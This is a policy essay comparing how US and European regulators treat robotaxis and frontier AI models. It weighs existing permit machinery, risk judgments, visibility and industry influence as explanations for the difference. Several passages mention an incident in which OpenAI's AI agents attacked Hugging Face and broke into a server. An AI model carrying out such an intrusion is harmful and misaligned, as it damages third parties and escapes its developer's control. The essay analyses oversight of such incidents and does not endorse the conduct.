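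The board that Schatz and Warner propose would be part of the Commerce Department, which also promotes American business. Congress separated the National Transportation Safety Board from the Transportation Department in 1975 so that the board could criticize the department's agencies. An AI investigator would need similar independence, especially if the Commerce Department had assessed the model before the incident.

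In 2022 the United States created a weaker board of this kind for cybersecurity, the Cyber Safety Review Board. It investigated major hacks but could not compel companies to provide evidence. Its members included technology executives, which raised concerns about conflicts of interest. The government dismissed its members in January 2025. An AI board would need legal power to obtain evidence. It would also need to be established by statute, so that an administration could not close it so easily.

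Investigators would need the exact version of the model, its instructions, the test environment and complete logs. They would also need to rerun the model safely, because its written reasoning may not fully explain what it did. A developer would therefore have to preserve a dangerous model that it might prefer to delete. Few people outside the leading companies have the skills for this work, and the companies can usually pay them more. The transportation board handles a similar problem by letting manufacturers' engineers help gather facts while its own staff determine the cause.

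## Does existing machinery explain the stricter treatment of robotaxis?

Many proposals for controlling frontier AI copy powers that regulators already hold over cars. Only robotaxis face those powers today, and the simplest explanation is that California had a department for licensing cars long before anyone built a robotaxi. Officials may also consider robotaxis more dangerous than frontier AI. These explanations are hard to separate because people who worry about a technology tend to create agencies to control it.

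### Two meanings of "stricter"

"Stricter" could mean that the law tolerates less risk from a robotaxi than from a frontier model. It could also mean that regulators are more likely to stop a robotaxi operator after something goes wrong.

There is strong evidence that regulators are more likely to stop robotaxis. The California DMV took Cruise's driverless cars off the road in 2023 and Waymo's off freeways in 2026, while no authority ordered OpenAI to stop anything after its agents attacked Hugging Face. But the DMV rarely uses this power. The California State Assembly counted 36 companies with permits to test with a safety driver, and only one, Cruise, that had lost its permits for deployment and driverless testing.

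It is much less clear that the law tolerates less risk from robotaxis. The DMV can ground cars to prevent one severe injury. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, but it mostly uses that threshold to determine what a developer must plan for and report. It doesn't permit harm below the threshold, and anyone a model injured could still sue for negligence. Neither the DMV's rules nor SB 53 sets an acceptable number of injuries per mile driven or per task completed, so there is no common scale for comparing them.

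### How driving came to need permission

US states began registering cars and licensing drivers in the early 1900s. The early licences did little for safety, since many states issued them without a test. But they established that a person needs the state's permission to drive on a public road and that the state can take that permission away.

In 1971 the US Supreme Court ruled that a state must normally offer a hearing before it suspends a driver's licence. In 1979, because of the danger on the roads, it allowed Massachusetts to suspend a driver's licence before a hearing if the driver had refused a breath test. The DMV's immediate orders against Cruise and Waymo also came before a hearing. A new AI agency that tried to halt a model before a hearing would have no comparable cases about AI to rely on.

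The federal government largely left car design to manufacturers until 1966, when about 50,000 people a year were dying on American roads. That year Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, which created the powers NHTSA now holds. Congress wanted the agency to write safety standards that would force manufacturers to improve their cars.

#### From rules to recalls

NHTSA did this for only a few years. Manufacturers could challenge a new standard in court before it took effect, and they won some important cases. In 1972 an appeals court sent back a rule on airbags and other automatic restraints because the agency had not specified the crash-test dummy precisely enough. In 1978 another court struck down much of a standard for truck brakes. Congress also turned against unpopular rules. In 1974 it banned NHTSA from requiring a device that kept a car from starting until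 people in the front seats fastened their belts.

Recalls did much better in court. In 1975 an appeals court held that the government could prove a defect in General Motors truck wheels by showing a significant number of failures, without identifying the engineering cause. This made recalls far easier to defend than rules, for which NHTSA had to justify its technical choices in advance.

*The Struggle for Auto Safety* (1990), by the legal scholars Mashaw and Harfst, argued that this legal environment pushed NHTSA from rules to recalls, rather than pressure from carmakers or other interest groups. Their 2017 sequel, *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference*, found that rulemaking nearly stopped between 1987 and 2002. When it resumed, NHTSA mostly required technology that manufacturers were already installing. Meanwhile, recalls grew until, in some years, they covered more vehicles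 than Americans bought new, although Mashaw and Harfst saw no demonstrable effect on overall road safety.

The law professor Cary Coglianese disputed part of this history, telling a Senate subcommittee in 2013 that the supposed slowdown in rules and surge in recalls did not hold up when tested against data. Mashaw and Harfst replied that one can learn little from government-wide statistics about how a particular agency adapts. The dispute matters less for robotaxis, where the pattern is clear. Cruise and Waymo have filed eleven recalls of their driving software, although no federal standard specifies how well that software must drive.

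Mashaw and Harfst describe an American legal culture that distrusts restrictions imposed in advance but accepts punishment and compensation afterwards. If they are right, the United States has treated OpenAI normally, because the company acted without asking permission and a state sued after something went wrong. California's robotaxi permits are then the exception that needs explaining, because they restrict companies in advance.

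#### California's 2012 statute

Google was already testing self-driving cars on California's roads when the legislature passed SB 1298 in 2012. No state law had specifically forbidden the tests. The statute required the DMV to write rules for testing and deployment by the start of 2015 and barred companies from offering autonomous cars to the public until the DMV approved their applications.

The legislature didn't have to create an agency to regulate self-driving cars, because the DMV already registered vehicles, licensed drivers and manufacturers, and held hearings on suspensions. Even so, the DMV took two years to write rules for testing with a safety driver, and didn't finish its rules for driverless cars until 2018.

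The legislature acted partly out of fear of self-driving cars, but it also wrote in the law's findings that it wanted to encourage the technology. Governor Jerry Brown signed the law at Google's headquarters. A permit gave Google a clear legal route to the market. Companies sometimes welcome a regulator that can approve their products, even if it can later withdraw that approval.

### Why the law often treats new risks more harshly

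In *Exorcists vs. Gatekeepers in Risk Regulation*, Huber (1983) argued that American agencies deal with familiar dangers by setting standards and with new ones by screening them. Under standard setting, a company can keep operating until an agency gathers enough evidence to justify a rule. Under screening, the company must prove that its product is acceptable before using or selling it. If nobody knows how dangerous the product is, an agency can refuse permission under screening but can't act under standard setting.

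One of Huber's examples is that the government set standards for cars but screened aircraft. California in effect now treats robotaxis like aircraft rather than cars. A robotaxi company must complete 50,000 test miles at each of two stages before it can apply to carry the public, while a teenager can get a driving licence after passing a short road test.

Huber thought this double standard existed mainly because regulating old risks provokes more political opposition than blocking new ones. Regulating an old risk makes existing companies spend money and may take away products that people already use. When regulators block a new risk, people lose only a benefit they have never had, so few complain. Most voters would object if the state made them pass a 50,000-mile test to keep driving.

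Huber's argument explains why robotaxis face stricter rules than human drivers, but it does not obviously explain why they face stricter rules than frontier AI, which is even newer and needs no licence in the United States. Part of the reason may be that chatbots became popular before any legislature seriously considered licensing the models behind them. By then, blocking a model would have taken away a product that many people already used, so AI was already an old risk in Huber's political sense.

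Wansley (2016), in *Regulation of Emerging Risks*, concluded nearly the opposite of Huber. He argued that agencies usually fail to regulate new technologies early because they need a great deal of information to justify a rule. While they wait for it, the new industry consolidates and gains political influence. One of his examples was NHTSA's failure to regulate autonomous vehicles.

Huber and Wansley can both be right about robotaxis. NHTSA waited, as Wansley would expect. California's legislature ordered screening before there was a robotaxi industry to resist it. Frontier AI seems to fit Wansley's account better, except that legislators have also waited, even though they don't face an agency's burden of proof.

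### What each explanation predicts

Existing machinery is one of at least five explanations for the difference. Each leads to a different expectation about who will face strict treatment.

| Explanation | What we should see if it is right |
|---|---|
| Existing machinery | Similar conduct leads to a faster stop where an agency already has permits and experience of suspending them |
| A judgment about relative risk | Officials are stricter with the technology they consider more dangerous, even when their powers over both are similar |
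| Visible harm that is easy to attribute | Officials act fastest when there is video, a likely victim and one obvious company to blame |
| State ownership of the roads | States control everything that drives on public roads closely, and private computing much less |
| Industry influence | Companies with more money and political support face weaker rules, whatever they make |

In each comparison below, the regulators' powers differ while some important factors stay the same. Other factors also differ, so none of the comparisons is a controlled experiment.

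### Waymo's cars in California, Arizona and Texas

Waymo runs much the same software in every state, so the technology is unlikely to explain differences between states. Arizona lets a company run driverless cars once the company certifies that they meet certain conditions and gives the police a plan for dealing with them. It has no equivalent of California's staged permits.

Texas had similarly weak powers until recently. Under its 2017 law, driverless cars could use public roads if they complied with certain federal laws, were registered and titled in Texas, and carried data recorders, according to the Texas Legislature's *Bill Analysis*. The law also stopped cities from adding their own rules, so no local official could overrule Waymo when it declined the Austin school district's request in November 2025.

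A 2025 Texas law, SB 2807, requires commercial operators to obtain an authorization. The Texas DMV can revoke an authorization or restrict operations under it (Texas DMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*). Enforcement had begun by 2 June 2026, when the department opened a public complaint process (Texas DMV's *Texas Begins Enforcement of Commercial Automated Vehicle Requirements* (2026)). But The Dallas Express reported that the department has said it is unlikely to act unless a vehicle's behaviour could cause serious bodily injury or death.

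In November 2026, only California ordered Waymo off its freeways, and the company withdrew voluntarily elsewhere (Dnistran, in *Waymo Pulls Its Robotaxis Off All U.S. Highways After California Ban*). Arizona fits well with the explanation that existing machinery accounts for the stricter treatment of robotaxis. Waymo's cars had driven into freeway construction in Phoenix six times that April, and the only limit on freeway driving that followed was one the company imposed on itself.

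Texas fits this explanation less well. For five months, its DMV had had the power to restrict Waymo's service, and cars entering work zones at freeway speed could plainly cause a serious injury. Texas officials may have seen no need to act once Waymo had withdrawn. Also, the two incidents that California cited happened in California. Faults are more likely to appear where the cars drive most, and Waymo has driven 55 per cent of its driverless miles in California, compared with 8 per cent in Austin.

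Uber's 2016 dispute with California is a clearer comparison. That December, the company began testing self-driving cars in San Francisco without a permit, arguing that it didn't need one because a person monitored each car. The DMV had no test permit to suspend, so a week later it revoked the registrations of all 16 cars. Uber sent the cars to Arizona, whose governor, Doug Ducey, welcomed them. California had acted quickly without relying on new technology rules, using a vehicle registration system about as old as the automobile.

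Arizona had no permit system like California's, but Ducey still suspended Uber's tests within eight days after one of the company's test cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe in March 2018. A government can therefore stop dangerous cars without such a system if the harm is bad enough. Arizona acted only after a death, though, while the California DMV acted on Waymo before anyone was hurt.

### Waymo and OpenAI in the same week

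California restricted Waymo and sued OpenAI within five days of each other. Neither the freeway incidents nor the July attack had caused a reported injury, but only Waymo had to change anything immediately.

In the lawsuit, Attorney General Rob Bonta asked for an injunction, so he wanted the power to change how OpenAI tests its models. This is evidence that California was not simply less worried about AI than about robotaxis.

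Industry influence doesn't explain the difference between the two companies very well either. Alphabet, one of the richest companies in the world, owns both Waymo and Google, a frontier developer. It has the same lobbying budget in both cases, but it needs California's permission to run a driverless car and not to train a model.

Influence may still have affected what powers California created. The DMV had the same staff and permit system for trucks as for cars, but its rules prohibited driverless heavy trucks until 2026, partly because of pressure from organized labour, according to FreightWaves' *California’s long wait for autonomous trucks may soon end*. A heavy truck can also do more damage than a car, so caution could have led to the same rule. Either way, the existence of an agency did not determine how strict its rules would be.

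Legal powers explain only part of the difference between the treatment of Waymo and OpenAI. Waymo's cars had repeated a mistake the company believed it had fixed, and road workers were in obvious physical danger, while OpenAI said it had deactivated the main model behind the attack. Different officials also made the decisions, since the DMV answers to the governor and the attorney general is separately elected. Bonta does not appear to have asked for a preliminary injunction, the quickest tool he had, so some of the delay may reflect his choices as well as the limits of his office.

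The incident's visibility probably helped the DMV. Potter reports that a video of the Waymo car trying to pass highway patrol officers circulated widely before the restriction became public. Nobody can film an AI agent breaking into a server in the same way. But state officials still had no quick way to stop OpenAI's testing after the company publicly accepted responsibility, eight days after the attack ended.

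### Driverless cars and driver assistance

California requires a permit for driverless cars but not for cars with driver assistance, a distinction that goes back to the 2012 statute. Both kinds of car use the same roads, and the same agencies oversee both, so state ownership of the roads does not explain the stricter treatment of driverless cars.

Driver assistance has been involved in more known deaths than automated driving. NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's Autopilot, closed in April 2024, identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which drivers' misuse of the system apparently played a part. Companies have reported two deaths in crashes involving automated driving since 2021. These totals can't be used to compare the danger per mile, because far more cars have driver assistance and they travel much farther. Still, regulators have not concentrated their strongest powers on the technology with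 the higher death toll.

The California DMV has moved much more slowly where it has no operating permit to suspend. It suspended Cruise 22 days after a crash. In July 2022 it accused Tesla of misleading buyers by calling its driver assistance "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving", but it didn't reach a decision until December 2025, and it then gave Tesla time to change its marketing before any suspension of sales. The Tesla case was slower partly because it was about advertising, and the DMV had to bring it on those grounds because it had no permit through which to challenge how the cars drove.

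This is some of the best evidence for the machinery explanation, though there are reasonable grounds for treating the technologies differently. A human can take over from driver assistance. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, points out in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that supervising a machine is monotonous and many drivers trust it too much, so this protection is weaker than it sounds. Grounding cars with driver assistance would also affect millions of private owners, whereas Waymo owns its fleet. Huber would expect regulators to hesitate before taking away something that so many people already have.

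Robotaxis also differ from supervised driving software in who takes the blame. When a person supervises the software, police can ticket that person and the public can blame them. A robotaxi has no one in the driver's seat, so the company is an obvious target. Under Texas's new law, the driving software counts as the operator, and the company that holds the authorization receives the citation, according to the text published by the Texas Legislature.

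This comparison therefore supports both the machinery and attribution explanations. It also shows that machinery can reflect a judgment about risk. California's legislators decided in 2012 that a car needed closer control once no human was watching the road. That distinction was sensible before anyone knew how people would use driver assistance, but the department has had to work within it ever since.

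### Frontier developers in the United States and Europe

OpenAI and Anthropic sell much the same models in the United States and the EU, but only the European Commission has a written power to take one off the market. As of early December 2026, the Commission had not taken any model off the market, which suggests that written powers alone do not explain strict treatment.

That result fits poorly with a simple version of the machinery explanation. It fits just as poorly with the idea that treatment follows officials' judgments about risk, since the EU took AI seriously enough to create the power but then did not use it.

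Several things could explain the Commission's caution. Its enforcement powers were only months old, and the model that led the attack was never on sale in Europe. The US government has also opposed European rules on American technology companies, so an order against one of them is a diplomatic matter.

Regulators' experience probably matters too. The California DMV began issuing test permits for self-driving cars in 2014 and suspended Pony.ai's permit for driverless testing in 2021. By the time it acted against Waymo, its staff had dealt with Cruise, rewritten their rules and learned what evidence they needed. If existing machinery explains quick enforcement, it has to include staff who have used the powers before, and Europe has few of them for AI so far.

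### A restriction despite 82 per cent fewer injury crashes

Waymo's safety record is a direct test of whether regulators act according to measured risk. Waymo compared its crash rates over 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026 with those of human drivers in the same areas. Its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82 per cent fewer than the human rate of 3.77. Over the full distance, that is about 180 injury crashes, compared with about 1,020 expected from human drivers. The rate of crashes causing serious injury or death was 95 per cent lower.

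Waymo counted crashes regardless of who was at fault, and it weighted the human figures towards the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. The human rate includes an adjustment for the estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56 per million miles and the reduction would still be about 74 per cent. Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough to measure its effect on deaths alone.

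Researchers outside the company have found similar results. IIHS studied about 50 million of Waymo's driverless miles from between 2021 and 2024 and found 81 per cent fewer injury crashes than with human drivers, and 68 per cent fewer of all crashes that a person would typically report to the police. IIHS could not calculate a rate for other operators, because only Waymo published its driverless mileage.

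The Governors Highway Safety Association, which represents state highway safety offices, thinks the public holds robotaxis to the wrong standard. In its *New IIHS Research Finds Waymo Driverless Vehicles Crash Less Often* (2026), chief executive Jonathan Adkins said that people had expected autonomous vehicles to be flawless while accepting human drivers who kill more than 36,000 people a year. He warned against overreacting to a single incident or viral video.

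#### Why a good average is not enough

Waymo's figures do not cover the driving that the DMV restricted. The company compared only surface streets, because it had too few freeway miles for a useful comparison. A record on surface streets is some evidence that the software drives well in general, but it can't show how the cars behave when cones close a freeway lane.

Even a good average safety record on freeways would not excuse a specific fault that keeps recurring. In March 2019 the United States grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after two crashes, although flying remained far safer than driving. Regulators had reason to think that this type of aircraft had a dangerous fault, so they did not need to decide whether air travel was safe on average. Grounding it could remove that danger while still letting passengers fly on other aircraft, which had a good safety record.

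Who is in danger also matters. Even if Waymo's passengers are safer than they would be with a human driver, a road worker standing behind a line of cones gets little of the benefit and bears most of the risk from this particular mistake.

How serious a fleet's mistakes look depends partly on whether regulators think of each car or the software as the driver. A person who entered 11 closed freeway lanes in six weeks, as Waymo's fleet did between 1 October and 9 November, would probably lose their licence. But if the fleet kept up its pace of a year earlier, two million miles a week, it drove more than 11 million miles in that time, about as far as 850 Americans drive in a year. Eleven mistakes seem much less alarming when spread over that many people. To judge the record under either view, regulators would also need to know how many work zones the cars encountered.

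Adkins's warning has more force against a ban on Waymo's whole service than against the freeway order. If the DMV had imposed such a ban because of the video from Interstate 280, many passengers would have switched to human drivers, who crash more often. Huber made the same point about food and drugs in 1983, complaining that agencies could not compare a new product with the riskier one it would replace. The freeway order could have a similar but smaller effect if passengers who need a fast trip take a human-driven car. Nobody can calculate the net effect on injuries without Waymo's freeway crash rate.

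The DMV acted anyway because its rules required it to judge whether an operating condition was likely to cause a severe injury soon, not whether Waymo was safer than the average driver, let alone an AI model. The restriction therefore suggests that regulators respond to dangers they can identify and have the power to remove. It is almost no evidence that officials had compared robotaxis with other technologies and found them worse.

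### Is the machinery itself a judgment about risk?

The strongest objection to the machinery explanation is that legislators had reasons for creating the agencies and permits. Congress created federal car safety powers in 1966 because it thought too many people were dying in crashes. California's legislators required permits in 2012 because they thought driverless cars needed official approval. Saying that robotaxis are treated strictly because the machinery already existed may only mean that earlier legislators judged cars to be dangerous.

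The lack of similar machinery for frontier AI also reflects policy choices. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 after the legislature had passed it, and in September 2026 the White House chose a voluntary accord with AI developers. In both cases, stronger options were available. Some of the reasons for lighter rules are respectable. The American Enterprise Institute, for example, argues that mandatory transparency is the right place to start because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can follow. But a legislator who accepts that argument is still deciding how much risk to tolerate in the meantime.

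The timing strengthens this objection. California adopted its new robotaxi rules in April 2026, four months after SB 53 took effect. The state was adding to its powers over robotaxis while its new AI law relied on disclosure and fines, so the powers it already had over cars can't fully explain the stricter treatment.

#### Nobody compared the two technologies

The best reply is that none of these decisions compared robotaxis with AI. In 1966, Congress was thinking about human drivers and badly designed cars. In 2012, a decade before ChatGPT, California's legislators were thinking about cars without drivers. In his veto message, Newsom discussed the size of AI models and where people use them, but did not rank them against cars.

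He took the danger seriously even as he vetoed the bill, and agreed with its author that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe". A person can believe that AI is more dangerous than robotaxis and still oppose a particular AI bill because it seems badly designed or too harmful to innovation. The different outcomes therefore aren't evidence of which technology officials feared more.

The existing-machinery explanation refutes the claim that someone judged robotaxis to be the greater risk. But the weaker treatment of AI can still be a decision, because legislators who know about a danger and leave it alone are responsible for that choice, whether or not they thought about cars. The explanation will also get weaker with time. Bonta has already publicly compared AI with cars and toys, and members of Congress now have bills that would create emergency powers over models.

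Existing machinery makes some of these choices easier than others. California licensed robotaxis by adding a programme to a department that already had offices, hearing procedures and a century of experience in taking away permission to drive. To license frontier models, it would have to recruit scarce experts and invent the tests. A legislature equally worried about both would probably still regulate robotaxis first.

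Legislators have given most new AI duties to existing agencies. SB 53, for instance, relies on California's emergency office and attorney general. Existing machinery explains New York's approach less well. The state put its AI oversight office inside the Department of Financial Services, which licenses banks and insurers and has experience revoking licences, but it chose not to require a licence for frontier models.
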